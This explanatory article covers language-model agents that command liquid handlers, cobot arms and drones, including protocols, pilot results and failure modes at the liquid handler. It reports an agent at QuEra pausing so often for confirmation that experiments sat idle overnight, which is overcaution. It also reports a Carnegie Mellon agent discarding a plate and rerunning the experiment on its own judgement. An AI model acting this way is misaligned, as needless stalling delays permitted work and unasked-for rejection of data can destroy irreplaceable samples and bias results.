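# Language-model agents in charge of laboratory robots, cobot cells and drone fleets: the safety questions

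## How does a language model come to move a machine?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, including plans and computer code. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives information, selects an action for other software to carry out, receives the result, and repeats this until it reaches a goal. Most agents work with files, databases and websites, but some now operate physical machines, including laboratory robots, robot arms and drones. An agent that plans a task and sends commands to one or more of these machines is called an orchestrator.

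Computers chose and ran experiments long before language models existed. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King dates the first AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment to 1990. King's group later built Adam, a robot that selected and ran its own yeast-genetics experiments, and Eve, which screened drug compounds. King credits Eve with the basic design of the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them and the results guide the next choice. Language models entered this work with Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues published in 2023. It performed chemistry tasks by combining language models, now several generations old, with web search, documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation.

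### Three kinds of machine

A liquid handler is a laboratory robot that draws up and dispenses measured volumes of liquid. Its pipettes hang from a moving frame above a deck, where a technician has laid out tubes, disposable tips and plates (trays of small wells). It accepts commands such as "pick up these tips" or "draw 100 microlitres from well A1 at this height and speed". Its own computer, the controller, turns each command into timed movements of the frame and the pipette plungers, and on many models it also senses the surface of the liquid. The commands have to specify how to handle the liquid. Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, told *Nature* that robots need very specific programming for a liquid's viscosity, the speed at which it is drawn up and the position of the pipette. Mint's *Anthropic's new AI system lets lab machines talk to each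 other* repeats his remark.

A cobot is a robot arm meant to work near people without a fence. A cobot cell consists of the arm and its tool, workpieces, sensors, fixtures and surrounding space. Cobots load machines, drive screws and pack boxes, and in laboratories they carry plates between instruments. The arm's controller receives a target position for the gripper, works out the angle of every joint, and then corrects the motors hundreds of times a second. It compares speed and force with limits set by the installer and stops the arm if either exceeds its limit. Other software can send the controller a target position, a whole program in the manufacturer's language, or the name of a stored program to start. The safety limits are usually in a separate, password-protected configuration that an ordinary program cannot change.

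A drone's controller is its autopilot. It keeps the aircraft level by adjusting the speed of each rotor hundreds of times a second, and it uses motion sensors and satellite navigation to hold a position or follow a route. It also applies settings that the operator chose before take-off. These specify what to do if the radio link drops or the battery runs low, and often include a geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross. Commands from outside are higher-level: take off, fly to this point, follow this list of points, hold this velocity, return, land. Many autopilots accept them in a shared message format called MAVLink. In a fleet, another program on the ground divides the work among the aircraft and keeps their routes apart.

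In all three cases, the language model sets targets, sequences and parameters, and a conventional software controller produces the motion. The model takes seconds to answer, and a drone that waited a second between corrections would fall.

### One request, from sentence to sensor reading

Suppose a scientist types, "Dilute this sample in eight steps and read the plate." The machine also needs a ratio for each step, the volumes, the wells, a mixing method and a wavelength for the reading. The orchestrator has to fill these in from the scientist's other documents, a description of the equipment or common practice. A common plan would halve the concentration at each step. The robot would put 100 microlitres of water in each of eight wells, move 100 microlitres of sample into the first, mix, move 100 microlitres of the mixture into the second, and so on. The eighth well should then hold 1/2⁸,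 or 1/256, of the original concentration.

The plan next becomes either a series of tool calls or a script. A tool call is a structured request from a language model that other software carries out. One transfer might look like this:

`{"tool": "transfer", "from": "A1", "to": "A2", "volume_ul": 100}`

The model produces only these characters. A conventional program reads them, looks up the function called "transfer" and runs it. If the model writes a script instead, the same transfer appears as one line inside a loop that repeats eight times. Either way, the command reaches a driver, software that translates general commands into those a particular device accepts. The driver passes the translated commands to the controller, which moves the motors, and readings come back along the same path.

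*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly this task, run on real equipment at Google in eleven steps with food dye in water. The agent had one tool for inspecting the deck, one for testing a program against a simulated copy of the deck, and one for sending the program to the hardware. The third tool repeated the simulated test before anything moved. Drivers built on PyLabRobot, an open-source library, controlled a Hamilton liquid handler. A small six-jointed arm carried the plate to a reader that measures how much light each well absorbs, and the agent received the measurements as files in its workspace.

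In the first run, each step should have cut the concentration by a factor of 2, but the plate reader showed a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5 for three of the dyes and 1.6 to 1.8 for the fourth. The error compounds with each step, so at a factor of 1.45 the eighth well would hold about a twentieth of the original concentration instead of a 256th. The program had passed the simulation, and the robot had gone where the program sent it. But the program used a default height that put the tips on the floor of the wells, where dense dye collected and some tips pressed flat against the plastic. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator found the mechanical cause by watching video taken from the side of the plate. With the tips raised 1.5 millimetres and mixing through the full depth of the well, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

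A language model may produce a sound plan that the controller cannot carry out, or a mistaken plan that the robot carries out precisely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, recommends testing separately whether the plan is valid and whether the robot executes it accurately.

The same layers exist for an arm and a drone, though the names differ.

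| Layer | Cobot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Put the finished parts in the tray" | "Photograph the north roof" |
| Plan | Order of parts, grip points, places in the tray | Points to visit, height, camera angle |
| Tool call or script | "Pick" with a part number, or a program in the arm's language | "Go to" with coordinates, or a mission file |
| Driver | Translates into the manufacturer's commands | Translates into autopilot messages such as MAVLink |
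| Controller | Computes joint angles, regulates motors, monitors speed and force | Keeps the aircraft stable, follows the route, applies the geofence |
| Motors | Joints and gripper | Rotors and camera mount |
| Sensors | Joint position, force, camera | Motion, satellite position, battery, camera |

Some laboratories add another layer between the orchestrator and the driver. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent can propose an action but cannot send commands directly to the instrument. Each proposal must first pass a validator, conventional software that checks a command or program before it may run.

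### Who chooses the steps, and when

Two systems with identical layers can still differ in how much of the work exists in writing before the machine starts. Three arrangements recur.

In a *reviewed program*, the model writes the whole program, and people read it before running it. Google's supervised runs worked this way, one stage of the experiment at a time. The operator's approval applied only to the script that had passed the simulation, so the agent could not get approval for one script and run another. The reviewer sees every command in advance but has to judge the commands against a deck that may not match the program's assumptions.

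Under *live control*, the model sends a command, receives the result and then chooses the next command, so there is no program to read before the run. People can approve steps as they come up, or they can set operating limits in advance, which are the approved ranges of speed, volume, temperature, place, material or budget within which the orchestrator may act. In laboratory use, for example, the instrMCP software in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) shows the experimenter a dialog box for approving each instruction that would change an instrument's settings.

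With a *fixed script*, the model develops a program by trial, and the program then runs without it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of aligning a laser. Claude adjusted the laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could write a script that did the alignment with a single command. The finished script is ordinary software, which engineers can read and test like any other. Developing it is riskier, because the trials take place on real hardware. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, agents had live control of a working laser for a night while they ran hundreds of unattended trials to improve a recovery script.

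At least one published pilot of Anthropic's hardware interface departed from a fixed script, although the software company noze, whose *Model Hardware Standard* recounts the QuEra work, sees that pattern in all of them. By noze's own account, an agent at Carnegie Mellon University chose during the run to discard a plate with a poor result and repeat the experiment over a narrower range of concentrations, with no human intervention. The arrangements can also be mixed. In one of Google's unsupervised experiments, the agent wrote a complete program for each cycle, and in some runs it studied the results before writing the next. The amount of work done between two decisions is therefore more informative than the label.

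### The Model Context Protocol

A tool call needs an agreed format, or every pairing of a model with a tool would need its own connecting code. The most widely used format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*). The standards body oneM2M describes MCP as a unified interface between language models and external data and computing functions. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The agent's software, called the client, sends calls to the server and passes the results to the model.

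The example call published with the newest version on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in July uses a tool named "search" to look for "otters". A call to swing a robot arm across a bench would have the same form. The format does not show that the first is harmless and the second potentially dangerous, so the server, the software around the model or the machine has to make that distinction.

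The July version also made the protocol stateless, which means that each request carries everything needed to handle it and the server keeps no record of a session. This hardly matters for a web search, but on a laboratory deck a used tip stays used and an emptied well stays empty, so other software has to keep track of them. Delley and colleagues use a "digital twin", a continuously updated model of the deck that persists from one program to the next. The July version also lets a server answer a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then sends the call again with the answer attached. A developer can add a human approval step at that point, but the protocol does not require one.

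### The Model Hardware Standard

MCP carries a model's call to a server but does not specify how a centrifuge or a robot arm should be presented to the model. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to fill that gap for any device with a programmable interface and any company's model. The project began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia.

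Its core is a standardised driver with a small set of basic commands, or primitives. "Read" obtains a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces the device on the network in a common format so that agents can find it. Much of what an operator knows about a machine is not in its software; Anthropic's example is the weight of a robot arm. The design's distinctive feature is a set of tags in which the user records such facts in plain language, either by typing them or by answering an agent's questions. The agent works from a reference file that the driver generates from these tags, which lists what the device measures, what can be adjusted and which safety limits will be enforced.

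An agent can control machines by making tool calls through MCP, typing commands at a command line, or writing code files that chain commands to several devices. Code files are used for long tasks and for operations that run faster than a model can reason. Tool calls suit live control, and code files suit reviewed programs and fixed scripts, though Anthropic's description doesn't link any method to a particular one of these arrangements.

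The design's weak point is that each limit in the reference file begins as a sentence somebody wrote. If that person leaves out the weight of a new gripper or gives a speed in the wrong unit, the driver cannot detect the mistake independently and may enforce the wrong figure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore calls for hardware limits that do not depend on the standard, and for interlocks (mechanisms that prevent motion unless a stated condition holds) that keep working when the model or the network fails. It also proposes adding standard units, hazard classes, signed calibration records, and a statement of whether each command can be reversed. That statement would be especially useful for "write", since the same primitive could change a display setting or start a motor.

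Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the standard already covers. When noze checked on 29 August, Anthropic had not published the specification, its licence, a written security model or a conformance suite (tests that show whether a driver follows the standard). Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* likewise found no release date and no plan for who would govern the standard. Anthropic has promised to make it open source after the preview, but does not appear to have released it publicly by early December 2026. The evidence about its behaviour comes from Anthropic and its pilot partners, who report quick integration and a few blocked faults. Early adopters include the liquid-handler maker Tecan and the cobot makers Universal Robots and Doosan Robotics, but Anthropic's announcement names no drone manufacturer.

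### The older laboratory standards

Laboratories already had common languages for their instruments. SiLA 2, in use since 2018, describes each instrument as a set of features, and each feature as a set of commands and properties. UniteLabs, which makes SiLA 2 connectors, says that every parameter has a declared type, so software can determine in advance whether a command takes a number or text. This design is close to the read and write of MHS, but it is meant for programs calling other programs. According to *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a rival protocol, the SiLA 2 specification contains no provisions for AI or language models.

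The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) builds on OPC UA, a communication standard from industrial automation. OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* describes a hardware view of a device, which covers its parts, calibration and maintenance, and a functional view, which covers functions such as sensors, timers and motors. A client uploads a program template, starts it, follows its progress through defined states and collects the results. *LAP* criticises LADS for having no mechanism for composing new procedures during a run. This limit can be an advantage for safety, because an orchestrator that may only start templates already on the device has far fewer ways to go wrong, but the advantage disappears if the orchestrator may also upload templates.

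ZEISS's *R&D lab automation at scale* recommends SiLA 2 for research where workflows change often, and LADS for laboratories tied to manufacturing or company-wide systems. ZEISS makes instruments and has a seat on SiLA's board. A laboratory can keep either standard and still let a language model use its equipment. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), factory modules offer their skills as ordinary OPC UA methods, and a language model calls those methods through MCP. The OPC Foundation announced in April, in *OPC Foundation Advances OPC UA for the AI Era* (2026), that it would adapt its industry-specific specifications to AI agents.

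## What changes when a language model writes the commands?

Robots injured people and ruined samples long before language models could send them commands. Engineers reduce the danger by examining a program before it runs. This works only if the program that runs is the one they examined, uses actions they know, behaves the same way each time, and was written by someone who knows the machine and the room around it. An orchestrator weakens each of these assumptions to some degree. The pilots of the Model Hardware Standard give some idea of how much this matters on real equipment, although the partners chose what to report.

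### A program that nobody has tested

An automation engineer usually writes a program, runs it slowly with water or empty plates, corrects it, and then leaves it unchanged. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that a conventional workflow engine can still branch on a measurement, but it chooses among actions that somebody fixed before the run. An engineer can review those branches one at a time.

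An orchestrator may also have a short list of permitted actions, but nobody fixes their order in advance. With 20 tools and a task that takes 10 calls, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, not counting differences in volume, speed and position. Engineers can't test them all, but they can test the limits that apply to every sequence.

The same is true when a model designs experiments in rounds, because each round depends on the results of the last and the later designs don't exist when the first plate goes into the machine. *The lab OS wars* (Buntz, 2026) reported a large campaign of this kind, which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced on 5 February 2026. GPT-5 autonomously designed and revised experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with material extracted from cells instead of living cells. Engineers can't test the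 later designs beforehand, but they can test a validator, which can confirm that the volumes fit the well and that the reagents are in stock. The validator can't confirm that the reaction will work, which is what the experiment is meant to find out.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested their system's checks before giving the agent an experiment. They induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. All six were bad starting conditions that a camera or a status message can reveal, so the test is good evidence about how the system handles faults of that kind. It provides almost no evidence about how the system handles plausible commands with the wrong content, such as a transfer into the wrong well or ten times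 the intended volume.

The agent then ran the dilution experiment that noze recounted, in which it discarded a plate and started again. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug. At the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, the readings saturated (stopped rising with concentration). The curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (a perfect fit would give 1). The agent halved the top concentration, repeated the experiment on a fresh plate and accepted the result.

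An experienced scientist would probably have done the same, and the team had designed the workflow to allow it. But every command in the repeat was within the machines' limits, so no interlock would have stopped it. If the plate had held the last of a patient's sample, the same commands would have thrown it away. An agent that discards poor fits and repeats an experiment until the curve looks right will also sometimes get a good curve by chance. Operating limits for this kind of work have to cover how much material the agent may use and when it may repeat a run, as well as speeds and temperatures.

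The standard doesn't specify how much of this authority an agent receives. In a pilot at the University of Washington, an agent watched a reaction that copies DNA and asked the researcher whether to stop it. When the researcher agreed, the agent stopped the reaction and cooled the sample to 4 °C.

### Different commands from the same request

A conventional program makes the same moves whenever it receives the same inputs. A language model usually generates each word by sampling from a set of probabilities, so it can write two different programs for the same request.

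*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of such programs at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The team's agents turned plain-language descriptions of chemistry experiments into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a large liquid handler. The team tried 20 arrangements of agents on five experiments of increasing difficulty, ran each arrangement ten times, and compared the results with procedures written by hand. The language models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now several generations old, so the kinds of error are more informative than the error rates. Runs also varied in which agent wrote the final list of steps. One agent had that job, but others sometimes produced the list early, so the team made the system stop as soon as a final list appeared.

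A system like this needs many test runs, because a few runs without a failure are only weak evidence that failures are rare. Ten such runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the model, its instructions and the task stay the same, so the earlier results may not hold for a new version of the model.

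### Valid commands with the wrong content

Software can easily check whether a command has the right form, for example by confirming that a volume is a number, that the named well exists and that the pipette can hold the amount. AutoLabs went further by using conventional code, rather than the model, to turn the agents' list of steps into the file that drives the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues found that the code did this reliably, and that the serious errors were in the steps themselves.

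In one experiment, a robot was to dispense ethylene carbonate, a battery solvent, as a 1% solution, but GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure chemical. A 500-microlitre vial with 0.4% ethylene carbonate needs 2 microlitres of the pure chemical, or 200 microlitres of the 1% solution. A command to dispense 2 microlitres of the solution would deliver a hundredth of the intended amount. Both commands are valid, and both volumes are within the range of an ordinary pipette. In another experiment, the agent entered "ammonia" into a calculation tool instead of "28% ammonia". The tool accepted the name, and the agent used the wrong concentration.

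In the systems with several agents, using the stronger reasoning model o3-mini throughout reduced the average error in chemical amounts by 83%. Missing steps were harder to eliminate, and a format check cannot detect them. The published version of *AutoLabs* reports that the agents left out a necessary cooling step about half the time when the description did not state it explicitly, and almost never when it did. The system also reviewed its own work against a checklist, but a language model carried out the review. The review reduced errors without eliminating them, and one form of it added unnecessary steps.

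Human help had mixed effects. A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the designs, but didn't notice that the agents had left out stirring commands in one experiment and had not assigned caps to the correct plates in another. The second experiment heats mixtures to 80 °C, and some of them contain methanol, which boils at 65 °C, so an open vial could release flammable vapour. Three data scientists and software engineers also answered the system's questions, but had instructions not to correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their designs were less accurate than those the system produced when told to use its own judgement.

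The robot could load the files for the first four experiments every time and had occasional problems with the fifth. However, *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that it fully executed only two of the five. Rock-Torcivia does not explain why, so the cause may have been the designs, the robot or the time available for testing. A file that loads is weak evidence that the experiment will run, and even weaker evidence that it will run safely.

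### An author who has never seen the room

A language model that writes commands for a liquid handler has only the information in text, images and sensor readings. A person who programs the machine has usually stood in front of it, so they know that protein solutions foam, that one drawer sticks and that a colleague tends to leave a bottle in the path of the arm.

Genentech, a drug company, gave Claude a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample to run with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common laboratory protein. It aimed to match transfers that a human expert had made on the same plate. According to noze, Claude chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable.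 Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect the liquid.

Then bubbles in the protein solution caused an error. Bubbles change the volume a pipette draws up, confuse the level sensor and distort the final reading. Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. According to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, Claude had mistaken a physical problem for a software failure. The researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the team added the lesson to a set of reusable instructions. Anthropic cites the episode as an example of why Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

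Retrying is sensible in software, where a failed request usually changes nothing, but on a laboratory deck each attempt changes the liquid. A conventional script with the rule "on error, retry three times" would have made the same foam, so the mistake is not unique to language models. But an engineer could have read and changed that rule before the run, whereas Claude's response did not exist until the error occurred. However, a few sentences were enough to correct it.

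The right sensor can supply some of the missing knowledge. When a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific showed bubbles in a tube, the company's system proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge, a proper remedy. noze reports that Claude, which worked on lasers at QuEra, could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware because it understood the equipment only through its programs.

An agent also has to notice when an action has failed. *Labference*, a technical report dated 2 November 2026, introduces a benchmark for this ability in laboratory robots. One of its tasks is to load a balance to a target weight. If the target is 200 grams and the balance reads 150, the robot should add 50 grams. If a weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same, and the robot has to act on the reading rather than on its plan. The benchmark scores the choice of weight separately from the physical transfer,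 because a robot can get one right and the other wrong.

The benchmark's environments draw on LabUtopia, an existing laboratory simulation, and its first results include both kinds of failure. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, sometimes transferred the wrong weight without difficulty. A system driven by one of OpenAI's GPT models chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. It also took so long to reason that *Labference* counts the delay as a limit on practical use. Ten trials of one task cannot establish a reliable rate, but they suggest that a model with good judgement about outcomes may still depend on unreliable physical control.

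### Five seconds at one metre per second

If a model takes 5 seconds to respond, a machine moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 metres in that time. That is well beyond the reach of an ordinary cobot, so the arm would hit any obstacle in its path before the model responded. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 50 metres. If a controller checks for trouble 500 times a second, the same arm moves 2 millimetres between checks, and its braking distance adds to that. The function that stops a moving machine therefore has to be in the controller or in separate safety hardware. The model can choose where the arm goes next, but it is too slow to protect someone who steps in front of the arm.

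Holding the machine still while the model reasons solves only part of the problem, because the model's information goes out of date. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in 5 seconds, so a person outside the camera's view when it took the picture can be beside the arm when the command arrives. Something has to check the scene again immediately before the machine moves.

Waiting 5 seconds for each of a hundred decisions also adds more than eight minutes to a run, during which small volumes evaporate and reactions continue. A fixed script avoids these delays, and QuEra's pilot is the most thorough test of such a script.

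### The laser at QuEra

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms. Each laser has to stay at a precise frequency, and a feedback system "locks" it there. A knock or a change in temperature can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a neighbouring frequency and falsely appear locked. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock. QuEra's engineers had written a recovery script, but it worked only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds, according to noze.

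QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Four instances worked in a loop. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one studied the log and decided what to change. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the finished script reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and applies the matching remedy. It reports success only if a separate measurement confirms the wavelength.

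The engineers tested this script with seven types of disturbance, 100 times each. It recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds in simple cases and 10 to 14 seconds in the hardest. All five failures had the same cause in the test equipment, and the script did not report any of them as a success. During the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times, and the script recovered it every time.

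These are strong results for the script, but they don't measure how reliably Claude controls a laser. QuEra faulted its old script for handling only the failures its programmers had thought of. The new script covers many more, but it is also fixed, and it could fail on an eighth type of disturbance. The 43 natural jumps are some reassurance, since nobody chose them in advance.

The evidence about live control comes from the development work and from a second task, in which Claude adjusted twelve settings to make the lock quieter. During that task, the software detected and reversed every setting that broke the lock, and none of about 12,500 evaluations made the laser jump to another frequency. QuEra still uses Claude in the loop for this tuning. Mistakes are easier to correct on a test-bench laser than on a robot or drone, however, because engineers can undo a bad setting but not a spill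 or a collision.

Claude also stopped often to ask for confirmation before actions that it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra's team told Anthropic that it preferred too much caution to too little. That is reasonable for a laser, which can wait until morning, but a heated reaction may not be able to wait, and a hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits for an answer. As noze describes them, the pauses came from Claude's own judgement of the risk. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might not have stopped, so nobody should count such pauses as a safety function.

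### Where the accounts disagree

The partners wrote accounts for Anthropic's announcement, and some also published their own. The two versions of QuEra's work do not match.

| | Account with Anthropic's announcement, as noze reports it | QuEra's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing the earlier script | Several months | Two to three weeks |
| Improvement from tuning | About tenfold, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts of residual error | Fivefold reduction in residual frequency noise |
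| Trials during tuning | 363 experiments | About 12,500 evaluations |

The last two rows may describe different quantities, since one experiment could include many evaluations. The first row is a plain contradiction, which affects the claim about saved labour more than any claim about safety.

Two other differences matter more directly for safety. QuEra (2026) says in its press release that engineers "reviewed every step", yet the agents ran hundreds of trials overnight with nobody present. The engineers may have reviewed the steps afterwards, which would help them judge the script but could not have prevented a bad command. QuEra also says in its blog post that the limits on the equipment are enforced independently of the model, but in the press release it says that agents operate within them "by default". It doesn't explain in either document whether an operator can switch the limits off.

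Reports of the Genentech episode also differ on whether Claude repeated the same command (Digital Trends) or changed the settings each time (noze). The second version is more worrying for anyone who relies on a simple limit on repeated commands, because each attempt would look different.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found further discrepancies in Tetsuwan's case. In the announcement, the agent finds a centrifuge on the network and sends it commands to deal with the bubbles. In Tetsuwan's own report, the system asked a person over Slack, a messaging service, to carry the sealed plate to the centrifuge and back. Tetsuwan also reports that its model of pipetting precision beat the manufacturer's data sheet in 33 of 45 test sessions, while the announcement gives 31. That difference is small, but omitting the person is important because a reader of the announcement alone would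 credit the system with a physical recovery that needed a person's help.

### The comparison with human practice

The comparison so far has been with a well-tested program written by an expert, which many laboratories don't have. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that the fair comparison is with how people do the work now, including their mistakes, delays and plate changes at four in the morning. Tired technicians also skip wells and misread labels, and they rarely leave a complete record of these errors.

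QuEra's pilot supports this argument. Claude's script succeeded far more often than the experts' script and worked much faster than an expert at the bench. When QuEra compared Claude's settings with a specialist's on an independent instrument, the two performed equally well across most of the range. But the specialist's settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that added noise, which the instruments people normally watch during tuning did not show. Claude had examined the whole spectrum after every adjustment, which no person would have the patience to do thousands of times.

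People who know the room can also misjudge it. When Tetsuwan analysed its pipetting data, it found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the team. A language model that searches long records may find such patterns sooner. R&D World describes a demonstration by Tecan in which an AI system analysed 28 days of data from a group of liquid handlers and linked higher temperatures to more failures in detecting the liquid's surface. A fixed script would have reported each failure separately. The demonstration came from the manufacturer and included no figures on false alarms.

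The argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that the model should control the machine. Tecan's system found its pattern by reading data, and a laboratory could use it in the same way without letting it move a pipette. At QuEra, the daily benefit comes from a script that runs without Claude. The case for live control is strongest where the next step depends on a result that nobody can predict, as in Carnegie Mellon's dilution experiment. The evidence there is mostly about speed, with the university's experiments running about three times faster. To compare safety, a laboratory would have to count the errors, near misses and human interventions in the same task with and without the model in control, including failed runs.

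## What can go wrong at a liquid handler?

A bad command at a liquid handler can injure people or expose them to dangerous substances, damage equipment, use up an irreplaceable sample, or produce a wrong result that looks valid. A broken door is obvious, but a wrong result may go unnoticed until a later experiment fails.

### Injury and exposure

A liquid handler moves small volumes, often inside an enclosure, so the machine itself is usually less dangerous than the liquids on its deck and the heaters and centrifuges around it. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) points out that enclosures and interlocks reduce people's exposure to hazardous substances. But people still load the reagents, clear faults and empty the waste, and a spill inside the enclosure can reach them when they open the door.

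*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one wrong command about the order of reagents, the temperature or a hazardous material can cause a spill, a fire, an explosion or an injury. Adding two chemicals in the wrong order can release heat faster than the vessel loses it. Forcing the last drop out of a pipette tip too quickly can create an aerosol, a mist of droplets small enough to inhale, which is dangerous if the sample is infectious. A heater left on can ignite solvent vapour.

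A chemical's physical form can affect its safety. CAS, which compiles chemical information, published a chemist's account of a fire that started when someone mixed trifluoroacetic acid with sodium borohydride powder. Pellets would have reacted less vigorously. The department discussed the fire at a safety briefing, but four years later another fire started the same way. If an orchestrator's command specifies only "sodium borohydride", a validator that compares names can't distinguish powder from pellets.

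Most of these events would not appear in the robot's log, which would show each command as completed. A temperature probe, a gas or smoke detector, or a leak sensor under the deck would detect them. Ordinary deck sensors don't detect aerosols, so a laboratory has to limit dispensing speed to prevent aerosols and use an enclosure to contain them.

During an unattended run, nobody is there to smell burning. Flow Sciences, which sells laboratory enclosures, lists a 2014 fire at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a hot plate in a fume hood apparently switched itself on with nobody present. Six people had to evacuate, and nobody was hurt. Flow Sciences suggests the fire may have had another cause, but the recorded lesson was to unplug equipment when it is not in use. An orchestrator that sends a heater an "off" command leaves it connected to power.

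Mobile robots that carry plates between instruments could drive through a spill and spread it. According to *PREVENT* (2025), their laser scanners and force sensors don't detect small hazards such as a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle.

### Damaged equipment

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes breakages at the Hein Lab, a self-driving chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, where people had written the scripts. The glass door of a device that weighs out powder has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the line that opens it before the arm reaches in. Leaving out a different line would leave a vial inside the device, and the arm would then hit that vial with the next one.

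Many devices enforce their own limits, such as a maximum temperature for a hot plate. These limits don't cover what happens between devices. An arm's controller may reject a target below the bench but accept one where another arm is standing. One team built a tool that checks each command against rules about the state of all the devices, then asked a colleague to add mistakes to scripts as an inexperienced programmer might. On a test bench with cheap arms and cardboard mock-ups, the tool caught every mistake involving a door. It missed a collision between two arms because each arm used its own coordinate system, and converting between them gave an average error of 3 centimetres.

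Motor current, force readings and door sensors usually reveal a collision only after it has begun. Stopping the arm also carries a risk. Wattoo and colleagues note that somebody may bump into an arm that has halted while holding a volatile substance.

### Lost samples

Carnegie Mellon's agent discarded a plate with commands that no interlock would have stopped. An orchestrator could likewise destroy an irreplaceable sample by discarding it, drawing from the wrong tube, adding the wrong reagent or heating it too long.

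Sample checks have to happen before the command runs, because checking afterward can only document a loss. A barcode scan can confirm which tube is on the deck, and an inventory can mark a sample as irreplaceable and require a person's approval to use it.

*Current Nucleic Acid Extraction Methods and Their Implications to Point-of-Care Diagnostics* also notes that automated extraction can lose DNA or RNA that is present in only a few copies. If the later test finds nothing, the sample may have contained no target or the robot may have lost it. Adding a known amount of a harmless marker at the start would help distinguish the two.

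### Wrong results that look valid

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of programs that run without an error and still ruin an experiment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies DNA until there is enough to detect. Each batch includes a control with no DNA, which should stay negative. If the robot uses the same tip for a sample and then the control, it carries DNA into the control and turns it positive. In a common protein test, the robot should dispense the reference solutions from weakest to strongest, because traces of a strong solution left in the tip would distort a weak one.

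A scientist can tell from a contaminated control that something went wrong. Other mistakes leave no such sign, and repeating the measurement may not reveal them. A robot that delivers 10% too little liquid every time will produce repeats that agree with one another. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* cautions that consistent output is not enough, since viscosity, humidity, debris and bubbles all affect the volume delivered.

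An independent measurement can reveal the error. The plate reader exposed Google's faulty dilutions because each well had an expected concentration. If the sample's concentration had been unknown, there would have been nothing to compare the readings with. Laboratories can weigh a plate before and after dispensing, or include a well with a known result.

Setty and colleagues point out that corrupted data compound in a self-driving laboratory, because the system uses them to update its predictions and propose further experiments. By the time somebody notices, the laboratory may have to discard every round that followed the original mistake.

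### Three permitted additions

Suppose a well holds 360 microlitres and a validator rejects any single addition above 200. The orchestrator sends three commands, each adding 150 microlitres to what began as an empty well. The validator accepts all three, but the third brings the total to 450 microlitres, so 90 overflow into neighbouring wells or onto the deck.

An overflow of dyed water makes a mess, but an infectious or corrosive liquid endangers whoever cleans it up. The overflow may also cause neighbouring wells to give wrong results that look valid. An orchestrator could add the liquid three times without planning to. If a dispense succeeds but the confirmation is lost, an agent that retries will add the liquid again.

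The validator needs a running total. Before each addition, it should check that

current volume + added volume ≤ capacity.

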